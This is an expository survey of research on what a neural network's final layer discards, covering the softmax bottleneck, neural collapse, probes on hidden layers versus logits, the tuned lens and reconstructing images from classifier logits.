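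Godey and Artzi prove that two hidden units are enough in principle to remove this obstacle for a vocabulary of any size. If the rows of W are points on a circle, one for each token, an h that points towards a token's row gives that token the highest logit. Lengthening h from zero raises the token's probability from 1/C towards 1, so the model can give the most likely token exactly the right probability. Such a model would be impractical, because with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, h would need a length of about 130 million to put a token's logit 1 above its neighbours'.

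Models of realistic width can get many more of the top probabilities right. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves bounds showing that even a W filled with random numbers can produce accurate probabilities for a rather large number of the most likely tokens. Experiments with random and trained matrices supported the bounds. This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, which applies when the probability of every token must be exact, including the tens of thousands that almost never occur.

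The difficulty grows with the number of plausible next tokens. According to *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026), a model needs 2k hidden units to represent every distribution that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens. By this measure, GPT-2 small could handle 384 equally likely tokens and gpt-oss 1,440. The result assumes that the earlier layers can produce the ideal h for each context. If they can only approximate it, the required width is multiplied by a factor that depends on the logarithm of C/k.

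Zucchet and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial text whose true next-word probabilities they knew. Widening the last hidden layer considerably improved predictions where many words could follow, but made almost no difference where only one could. This is what one would expect if width limits how well a model represents broad distributions.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives more direct evidence on the rank of natural text. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a logit matrix directly to these frequencies, with no network to produce the hidden vectors. The matrix had rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. It fit the frequencies much more closely than the predictions of any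 trained Pythia model, including one with 12 billion parameters. The rank limit therefore cannot explain most of the models' errors on these strings.

Izzo cautions that training involved about 300 billion predictions, and that a matrix covering many more contexts might need a higher rank. The fit also gave every string its own 2,560 adjustable numbers, whereas a real model has to compute them from the text. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) reports that logit matrices from a wide range of modern models, covering many prompts and responses, have low approximate rank. This result describes the models' predictions, so it doesn't show what rank the text itself would require.

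A narrow final layer may do more harm during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has C components, one per token. Backpropagation multiplies this gradient by Wᵀ, which reduces it to d numbers and removes any part in the null space of Wᵀ. Across five families of language models, Godey and Artzi found that the removed part had 95–99% of the gradient's length. Because the two parts are at right angles, the remaining part still has about 14–31% of the original length, rather than the 1–5% that subtraction would give.

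In Godey and Artzi's experiment with eight models, the model with D = 4,096 needed 700 million training tokens to match the loss that the D = 32 model reached after about 11 billion. Changing D alters both what a model can represent and the gradients it receives, so this result alone does not show which one caused the difference. To separate the two, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent this language almost perfectly with a vocabulary of any size. Their model, which had 576 hidden units, learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but with 131,072 symbols it failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried. For current language models, the evidence that the final layer slows learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevents them from representing the most likely tokens.

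### Neural collapse

For classifiers with few classes, W always has a large null space, but the activations need not vary within it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the last hidden layer and W converge to a simple geometric arrangement. They called this arrangement, which has four properties, neural collapse.

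| Property | What happens as training continues |
|---|---|
| NC1: variability collapse | The activations of each class gather at their mean, so the covariance within classes tends to zero |
| NC2: symmetric class means | Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1) |
| NC3: self-duality | The row of W for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean |
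| NC4: nearest class mean | The predicted class becomes the one whose mean is closest to h |

The class means are vectors of equal length, arranged to keep all the classes as far apart as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle and are 120° apart as seen from its centre; with ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96°.

These properties imply that, on the training images, h and the logits carry nearly the same information. Under complete collapse, every training image of a frog has the same h, and so the same logits. Because the rows of W point along the class means, the differences between classes have no component in the null space. W still discards most of the dimensions of h, but those dimensions don't vary across the training images. Both h and the logits then carry only the class of the image.

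Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks across three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), seven image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, and many learning rates. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they examined the network with the lowest final test error. As training continued, the class means and the rows of W became more equal in length, their angles approached the predicted value, and the spread within each class shrank relative to the distance between classes. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the process is gradual and its signs appear before the training error reaches zero.

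No network reaches complete collapse in finite time. The usual measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, so a very small value means that the remaining differences within classes are small compared with the distances between classes. A probe may still be able to read those differences. For example, if background colour shifts h by a thousandth of the distance between two classes, a probe with large enough weights could still recover the colour from exact activations.

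Language models do not meet the conditions for this form of collapse. The symmetric arrangement requires roughly as many dimensions as there are classes, and a language model's last hidden layer has far fewer. Many contexts also have several possible next tokens, so the training error cannot fall to zero as it can for labelled photographs.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) report preliminary evidence that some form of collapse also occurs before the last hidden layer of image classifiers, which they call cascading collapse. If so, probing a layer or two earlier would recover less additional information about the training images. Their evidence for the last hidden layer is more extensive and shows that collapse differs sharply between training images and new ones.

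Hui and colleagues mostly confirmed the original finding on the training set, although VGG networks kept a noticeable spread within classes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Collapse did not occur on test images. An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, for example, collapsed only on its training images. Larger training sets brought the test activations closer to collapse but weakened collapse on the training set.

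Hui and colleagues also argue that the complete form of test collapse is impossible in practice. It would require the features of each new image to equal the mean of its most probable class exactly, whatever the size of the training set, so even a network trained on ten photographs would have to be as accurate as any classifier could be.

This evidence weakens a claim by Papyan and colleagues. They found that accuracy on new images improved during the same phase of training, and they attributed the improvement partly to collapse. In some of Hui and colleagues' experiments, networks with more collapse on the training set had last hidden layers that were less useful for a different task. They conclude that collapse mainly describes how a network fits its training data. On new images, the activations of a class still vary around their mean, and some of that variation can lie in the null space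 of W, where it has no effect on the logits.

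## When hidden layers predict the correct answer better than the logits

Variation in the null space of W cannot help a network choose a class, but a probe on the last hidden layer h may be able to use it. Testing this requires a fair comparison. Suppose researchers take a classifier trained on photographs from sunny days and train a probe on h with labeled foggy photographs. On new foggy photographs, the network is right 60% of the time and the probe 74%. This difference does not show that the logits lack information, because the probe learned from foggy photographs and the network's final layer did not.

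The right control is another probe, trained on the logits with the same foggy photographs. A probe on an earlier layer completes the comparison. With invented accuracies, the results might look like this:

| Predictor | Learned from foggy photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own output | No | 60% |
| Probe on the logits | Yes | 68% |
| Probe on h | Yes | 74% |
| Probe on an earlier layer | Yes | 85% |

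The rise from 60% to 68% comes from the change of task. The logits contained the information, but choosing the largest one was a poor way to get the answer from them in fog. The rise from 68% to 74% comes from a direction in h that the final layer does not use. The rise from 74% to 85% comes from information that the later layers have removed, or at least put into a form that a linear probe cannot read. The change of task may be the cause of all three rises, since training on sunny photographs does not favor keeping information that matters only in fog.

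The choice of layer can also bias the result. If researchers test twenty layers and report the best, it will often beat the last layer by luck, so they should choose the layer using separate data. Layers with more units also give a probe more features.

None of the studies below trained a probe on the logits in its main experiments. Most trained identical probes on h and on earlier layers. Comparing these probes can show whether the later layers lost information, but not how much the final layer discarded.

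### Unfamiliar images and the null space of W

Some evidence about the final layer comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ImageNet classifier has to assign one of its thousand classes to every image, even one that fits none of them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that confidently labels a crab "clapping". The paper compares detectors that compute a score from h, the logits or the probabilities, and flag an image if its score is high.

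The table shows results for BiT, a convolutional network with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer. Each figure is the percentage chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one, so guessing would give 50. Texture contains photographs of surface patterns, and iNaturalist those of living species.

| Detector | Computed from | Texture | iNaturalist | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
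| Highest probability | Probabilities | 79.8 | 87.9 | 77.3 |
| Energy | Logits | 81.1 | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| KL matching | Probabilities | 86.9 | 93.0 | 83.6 |
| Residual | h | 97.7 | 76.8 | 84.1 |
| ViM | h and logits | 98.9 | 89.3 | 90.9 |

The energy detector uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. The residual detector finds the 1,000 directions in which h varies most across training images and measures how much of a new image's h lies outside them. It did far better than the output-based detectors on Texture and worse than all of them on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues suggest that iNaturalist requires fine distinctions between similar classes, which the residual does not take into account.

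NuSA, an older detector, measures how much of h lies in the null space by dividing the length of the part of h that determines the logits by the length of h. It scored 95.5 on Texture, so BiT's final layer discarded directions that help separate surface patterns from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

ViM combines both sources. It multiplies the length of the residual by a constant, adds the result to the list of logits as if it belonged to an extra class, and applies softmax. The probability of the extra class is the score. The constant makes the extra logit as large, on average over training images, as the largest real logit. Ranking images by this score is equivalent to ranking them by

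α‖r‖ − log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ),

where r is the residual and α the constant. An image therefore looks unfamiliar if it has a large residual, small logits or both.

No detector in the table learned from labelled examples of unfamiliar images, so none had the advantage that new labels give a probe. However, the residual and ViM used statistics from 200,000 training images, while the highest probability and the energy need only the network's output. KL matching is a partial control for this difference, because it compares an image's probabilities with averages over the same number of training images. It still scored 11 points lower than the residual on Texture. A closer control would compute a residual from the logits.

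The difference was much smaller for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens. Averaged over the four datasets, energy scored 94.9, the residual 92.9 and ViM 96.2. This network has 768 hidden units for a thousand classes, so its logits can preserve all of h. If they do, ViM's small advantage over energy must come from the way energy reduces a thousand logits to one number, not from the null space. The network had also trained on a larger image collection than BiT, so its narrower hidden layer may not be the main reason for the smaller difference.

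### New classes and the loss of detail in late layers

Information can also disappear before it reaches h. In *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues attached linear probes to every layer of several image classifiers. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. In a 34-layer ResNet, this happened at layer 20. They call the layers after this point the tunnel.

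Layers in the tunnel do little to separate the classes further, but they reduce the number of directions in which the activations vary. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions whose variance was at least a thousandth of the largest variance in any direction. By the end of VGG-19's tunnel, this count had fallen to about the number of classes. This resembles neural collapse, but it develops over many layers. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values, so the network still depends on what these layers learned.

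They then froze the network trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes. In most experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel and less accurate inside the tunnel. All the probes learned from the same labels, so the labels cannot explain the drop.

The study compared only hidden layers. The network's output can't serve directly as a baseline because it has no logits for the new classes, although a probe could have learned to predict them from the ten old logits. The results also cover only linear decoding, so some information about the new classes may remain in directions with very little variance.

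Networks trained on fewer CIFAR-100 classes had longer tunnels, and their late layers were worse for a new task. In fully connected networks, adding layers lengthened the tunnel but did not change the number of layers before it. The last hidden layer of a deeper network may therefore be less useful for new classes, even if the network is just as accurate on its original ones.

The training loss has a similar effect. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on h for eight other image datasets. They also measured class separation, defined as

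R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

where distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. A value of 1 means that all the images of a class point in the same direction.

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
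| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 |
| Penalty on large logits | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Of nine losses compared, ordinary softmax cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the most useful features for most of the other datasets. The other eight losses all separated the classes more sharply. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other datasets was −0.93.

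Because losses differ in many ways, Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature in cosine softmax. This loss computes each logit from the angle between h and the row of W for that class, then divides it by the temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77 and lowered accuracy on Cars from 45.1% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%. The network kept losing detail about cars without getting better at ImageNet.

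The researchers compared the networks using CKA to find out which layers had changed. Corresponding layers were highly similar whatever the loss, until about the thirteenth of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third of the network. This fits their finding that average accuracy was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses when they trained the whole network further on each new dataset, which changes the late layers considerably.

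Kornblith and colleagues also tested the networks on the original classes, after replacing the final layer with one trained on 40,000 further ImageNet images. Networks with more class separation did better, and those trained with ordinary softmax did worst. The same h can therefore be better for the old classes and worse for new ones, as one would expect if the change of task explains the worse performance on the new ones.

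The Pets dataset lies between these cases, because 25 of its 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Translating a network's top ImageNet prediction into a breed gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for a linear classifier on h. This translation is the closest the study comes to a control on the logits. However, it uses only the largest logit and involves no training on the Pets images, so the 21-point difference combines the benefit of new labels with the benefit of a richer representation. A classifier trained on all thousand logits would separate the two.

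### The same classes in different images

The task can also change while the classes stay the same. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, most of the training images show the bird against its usual background. A network can then do well by recognising water, but it will fail on water birds photographed on land. Researchers therefore report accuracy for the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which the classifier does worst.

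Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear probes on the layers of frozen networks for this and several other kinds of shift. They trained the probes on the original training images in one version of the experiment and on images from the new distribution in the other. The baseline in both was a probe on the last hidden layer, trained on the same images. This is a fair comparison between hidden layers, but the main experiments have no matching probe on the logits.

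Earlier layers had a large advantage when the probes were trained only on the original images. CelebA and MultiCelebA are datasets of celebrity faces in which some combinations of attributes, such as blond men, are rare.

| Worst-group accuracy | Last hidden layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Uselis and Oh chose the best layer using labelled images from the new distribution, so their method still needs some of those images. A new classifier on the last hidden layer also beat the network's own output on all three datasets, even though it used the same activations and was trained on the same images. Uselis and Oh do not identify the cause. Comparing the earlier layers only with the original output would therefore have made their advantage look larger.

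The results on Waterbirds changed when the probes learned from many images from the new distribution. The probe on the seventh of the network's eight layers then scored 94.0%, and the probe on the last hidden layer scored 93.9%. The later layers had therefore kept the information about the birds in a form that a linear probe could read, but the probe trained on the original images had relied on the wrong directions in h.

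On MultiCelebA, the best earlier layer led by 27 points when no more than 3% of the new images were available for training, and by 6.3 points when all of them were. Much of the information was still in the last hidden layer, but finding it took more examples.

Coloured handwritten digits, whose colours predict the label in training but not in testing, provide better evidence that information is actually lost. An earlier layer of a ResNet still led by 16.8 points when the probes were trained on many new images. Uselis and Oh found similar results with non-linear probes and after controlling for the number of features, so neither the form of the probe nor the size of the layer seems to explain the advantage. The effects were much smaller in vision transformers, where an earlier layer led by 1.1 points on coloured digits and trailed by 0.2 points on noisy images from CIFAR-100.

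Uselis and Oh also measured how far test images lie from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images. For rare groups in the two face datasets, this relative distance was greatest in the last hidden layer. A larger distance makes a boundary fitted to the training images more likely to misclassify the test images, which may be why probes on earlier layers generalized better.

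A much larger study supports the idea that the change of task matters most. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested 15 vision transformers on 18 datasets to find the best place to attach a probe, by depth and by position within a layer. They used the final layer's output as the baseline and did not probe the logits. The gain over the baseline was larger on datasets where the baseline did worse (rank correlation 0.87). They also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the gain grew and the best depth moved towards the input.

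These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues used the test scores to choose the best location. The location that scored best most often was inside the layer and usually has more units than the layer's output, so some of the gain may come from a larger probe.

Their fine-tuning experiment avoids the comparison between datasets. They probed every layer before and after training the whole network on the new data. When the new images differed substantially from the original ones, probes on the middle layers were the most accurate before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy increased steadily with depth, as Alain and Bengio found in networks tested on the task they were trained on. Fine-tuning did not change the architecture, so the architecture could not have caused the last layers to do worse before.

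### Middle layers of language models

A language model's activations can be used for tasks other than predicting the next token. One common use is to turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to sort or search texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying texts, grouping them and ranking them by relevance. Some middle layer beat the final one on nearly every task, and average scores improved by 2% to 16%. The best layer was often about halfway through the model.

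Skean and colleagues treated all the layers alike but did not test embeddings made from the logits, so their results only compare middle and final hidden layers. The results also do not show that the final layers had lost the information. Grouping and ranking generally depend on distances between embeddings, with no trained classifier to give more weight to the useful directions. Large variation along a few irrelevant directions can distort the distances even if the embeddings contain everything needed for the task.

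Odonnat and colleagues repeated the comparison with trained linear classifiers on nine language models and 24 classification tasks. Using the layer at 60% of the model's depth instead of the final layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points, with a mean of about +0.5. This effect is much smaller than the main one Skean and colleagues reported, although the models and tasks were different.

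The probe's position within the layer mattered more. A transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. A normalisation step before the feedforward part rescales the activations. Attaching the probe just after this step, again at 60% depth, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the baseline, with a mean of 2.4. Normalisation adds no information about the text, and its output has as many units as the layer's output. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the information being in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

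Researchers also disagree about why middle layers do well. Skean and colleagues found that four vision transformers were most accurate on ImageNet at their final layers, while a fifth, AIM, was most accurate at its middle layers. They attributed this difference mainly to AIM's autoregressive training, in which it learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

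The later results fit this explanation poorly. Among the 307-million-parameter vision models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, choosing the best location gave an average gain of 4.4 points for a transformer trained on image labels and 1.8 points for AIMv2, which is autoregressive like its predecessor AIM. These gains reflect both depth and position within the layer, so they do not settle the question, but they suggest that how far the new task is from the training task matters at least as much as the training method. Skean and colleagues tested their vision models only on ImageNet, where the final layers of a network trained on image labels should do well.

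### Facts that language models rank correctly but do not state

A language model might also represent the correct answer to a question and still give a wrong one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* on three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). They used roughly 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which record label a musician is signed to and which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

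They defined knowledge as the ability to rank answers. A scoring method's result for a question is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which it gives the correct answer the higher score. Three of the methods used the model's output:

- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability of calling the answer correct when asked to check it

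The fourth method was a linear probe on a hidden layer, applied after the model had read the question and a proposed answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma was more likely to generate the correct answer in only three pairs, because "BMW" was more probable than "Volvo" and all four incorrect answers were more probable than "Volvo Buses". When Gemma was asked to check the answers, it ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

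The probe also did better than every output-based method in all twelve combinations of model and question type. Its score was on average 40% higher than that of the best alternative, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The practical gain was smaller. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, choosing with the probe would have raised it to 32.0%.

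The comparison did not include a probe trained on the logits. The hidden-layer probe learned from 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, while the output-based methods had no training. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping questions so that the probe could not memorise the facts in the test. It could still learn how activations for correct answers usually differ from those for incorrect ones, and a probe on the logits might have learned the same thing.

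Under the paper's own, stricter definition, knowledge is hidden only if a method with access to the hidden layers beats every method based on the model's token probabilities, including a classifier trained on those probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that a trained probe can find knowledge that three standard ways of scoring answers miss, but this knowledge may still be present in the logits.

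For a probe on the last hidden layer, it must be if W has full column rank, because the complete logits then determine h. A linear probe that scores an answer by v · h + c has an exact equivalent on the logits:

v · h + c = v · W⁺(z − b) + c.

The right-hand side is linear in z, so a linear probe trained on all the logits could in principle give each answer the same score as a probe on the last layer does. Gekhman and colleagues used the layer that worked best on a separate set of questions, and it may not have been the last layer. Only a probe on an earlier layer could have found something that no linear probe on the full logits can find.

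## What logits reveal about the input beyond the class

A language model's full set of logits can preserve everything in its last hidden layer, including information unrelated to the answer. But users often see only a few of the logits, and an ImageNet classifier has only a thousand in total. To find out what these smaller sets still reveal about the input, researchers have trained probes on them and tried to reconstruct the input image from them.

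### Yes-or-no questions about images

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested three vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. They asked each model whether a certain object was in an image and requested a one-word reply, which itself carries at most one bit.

Most of their tests used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects. The objects are cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. Each question identified one target object by its shape and the fewest other properties needed to single it out, as in "gray rubber cube". The researchers also added varying amounts of random noise or blur to the images, which often changed the models' answers from yes to no.

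They recorded the activations of every layer and the logits for the first token of the reply, then trained linear probes to predict facts about the image. To select k logits, they took the k tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data, so a probe used the same tokens for every question. With k = 2, these were "yes" and "no". The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on held-out images. L, the number of layers, is between 33 and 41 in these models.

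| Input to the probe | Target colour (accuracy) | Target size (accuracy) | Noise level (error) | Background objects (counting error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| L logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 1.51 |
| 2L logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| 15L logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Tuned lens, 2 tokens at every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
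| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The probe could barely predict the target's colour from two logits, but with L logits it did almost as well as with the best hidden layer. With only the 20 largest logits for each question, the probes' colour accuracy was at most 0.48.

The number of background objects was harder to recover. Two logits gave an error of 1.78 against a baseline of 2.00, but this small improvement may not be real. The data contains one question about each object, so crowded scenes appear more often, and always answering "seven" would give an average error of about 1.8. The improvement is clearer with 15L logits, or roughly 500 to 600, which gave an error of 0.84.

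Two logits predict the noise only weakly in the results of Fedzechkina and colleagues, although they describe the accuracy as high. The error of 0.78 means that the two logits account for about 22% of the variation in noise level. The probe identified the type of noise 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One reason may be that half of the questions named an object that was not in the scene. The right answer to these is no, with or without noise, so a low "yes" logit may reflect the missing object rather than noise. Adding the logits of other spellings of "yes" and "no", such as "NO", cut the error to 0.10.

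### Reading intermediate layers with the tuned lens

The tuned lens is a method for turning a middle layer's activations into logits. Each layer of a transformer adds an update F to a running vector, known as the residual stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by W to get the logits. An earlier method, the logit lens, applies these two steps directly to the vector at a middle layer, as if the remaining layers would add nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this unreliable, partly because different layers can represent the same feature differently. In more than half the layers of the language model BLOOM, the logit lens's top prediction was often the last token the model had read.

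The tuned lens corrects for this with a matrix Aₗ and a vector bₗ for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ, but not the model's own weights, to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the lens is trained to match the model's output and not the correct next token, training does not push it to learn facts that the model does not use. Belrose and colleagues found that it predicted text better than the logit lens in every family of models they tried. One of the later alternatives, R-Lens, produces fewer irrelevant tokens than its predecessor, J-Lens, according to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026).

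Fedzechkina and colleagues used the tuned lens to compute the "yes" and "no" logits at each of the L layers. This gives 2L numbers per question, so the fair comparison is with 2L final logits. The final logits were better for colour, equally good for size and slightly worse for counting background objects. For a probe limited to this many numbers, access to the inner layers gave little overall advantage. However, the researchers fitted the lens on text alone, and a lens fitted on images might have done better.

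### What the question gives away

A vision-language model receives the question as well as the image, so a probe might recover a sphere's colour only because the question mentioned it. Every question named the target's shape, and many named its colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the properties that a question mentioned from those it did not. The mentioned properties were easier to predict, but probes also predicted the unmentioned ones with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers, which is better evidence that the logits contain information from the image.

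The question can also give a clue about the background. A description as long as "large green metal cylinder" is necessary only if the scene contains other cylinders, so long descriptions tend to go with crowded scenes. Questions about the everyday photographs in MSCOCO, which was also used in the experiments, give similar clues. For example, a question about a surfboard makes it more likely that the photograph contains a person, even before the photograph is examined. Probes were used to predict whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 0.50 (chance) with two logits, 0.73 with 2L logits, 0.92 with 13L logits, and 0.94 with the best hidden layer. A probe trained only on the words of the question would measure how well the question alone predicts a person, but the main comparisons do not include one.

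Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, ran a similar control and found that it can matter a great deal. They trained linear probes on the complete logits for the first token of the reply in seven vision-language models. A probe on LLaVA's logits told harmful requests from harmless ones with 90.1% accuracy, but a probe on the text alone, as encoded by a separate network called CLIP, reached 89.8%. When the task was to tell whether a photograph contained enough detail to answer a question about it, accuracy was 83.3% from the logits and 71.9% from the text alone, so the words of the question explained much less of the result.

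Zhao and colleagues also found that probes on the logits did slightly better than probes on the last few hidden layers. However, they took the hidden activations from a later step, after the model had generated the first token, so this does not mean that the logits held more information than the activations that produced them.

### Reconstructing photographs from logits

A probe tests for one attribute that researchers have chosen in advance. Reconstructing the whole image can turn up information that nobody thought to test for. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder, a network that takes the activations of one layer and outputs an image. They applied it to each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, including its 1,000 logits. Training minimised the squared difference between the pixels of the original and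 the reconstruction. The best output under this loss is the average of all the natural images that share the same logits:

f(z) = E[x | z]

If the logits do not determine which way a dog is facing, this average combines left-facing and right-facing dogs into a blur. Even so, the reconstructions kept the colours and the rough positions of large objects.

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) added two terms to the decoder's loss to get sharper images. The first compared the features that another network computed from the original image and the reconstruction. The second rewarded the decoder for producing images that a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, classified as real. The new reconstructions had realistic textures, but the objects in them were often unrecognisable.

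Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, obtained much better results with a more powerful generator. It starts from 120 random numbers and builds up an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with the logits controlling the scale and offset of the activations at many stages. The discriminator also receives the logits and scores an image x by

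D(x, z) = (w + Vz) · Ψ(x),

where Ψ is a deep network and w and V are learned weights. The term with w measures whether the image looks real, and the term with V measures whether it fits the logits. The generator trains to raise this score, so it has to produce images that are both realistic and consistent with z.

The reconstructions preserved colours, textures and backgrounds, and usually showed a recognisable object of the right kind. They did not reliably preserve the exact positions of objects, their number, or whether the scene was mirrored. The classifiers had trained on shifted and mirrored copies of images, which may be why their logits lacked this information. Reconstructions of photographs that the classifier had mislabelled were about as good as the others.

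To find out why earlier attempts had failed, Teterwak and colleagues also applied the 2016 method to the logits of the same modern classifier. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and judged the new method's image closer 87.5% of the time. Both methods used the same logits, so the earlier failures came from the decoder, not from missing information. An automatic measure of visual similarity slightly favoured the older method, but that method trains on a very similar measure.

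### Adversarially trained networks

Teterwak and colleagues compared a standard 152-layer ResNet with one that had undergone adversarial training, which includes images with small changes designed to make the network misclassify them. Four judges preferred the reconstructions from the adversarially trained network 76.5% of the time, and those reconstructions also scored better on the automatic measure. They varied less, too, when the researchers changed the random numbers and kept the logits fixed.

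Teterwak and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the logits hold more information about the image. However, *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports that it reduces the Fisher information a representation holds about the input, which measures how strongly the representation responds to small changes in the image. The paper also notes that the features of adversarially trained networks are easier to invert. A standard network's logits may vary with tiny pixel details that a decoder cannot interpret, while an adversarially trained network's logits vary more with shapes and colours. The human comparison is therefore better evidence that adversarial training increases the information a decoder can recover than that it increases the total information in the logits.

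### How much the generator adds

A convincing reconstruction can contain details that were never in the logits. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this when they reconstructed colour images from features computed on greyscale copies. The decoder often made the sky, sea and grass the right colour because it had learned their usual colours. It left some other areas grey and occasionally produced the wrong colour.

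Generating several images from the same logits helps to identify details the generator added. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) includes ten reconstructions for each layer it examines, some of them from class probabilities alone. Details that differ between the ten cannot have come from the probabilities, but those that stay the same could have come from either the probabilities or the generator, which may produce the same typical background every time.

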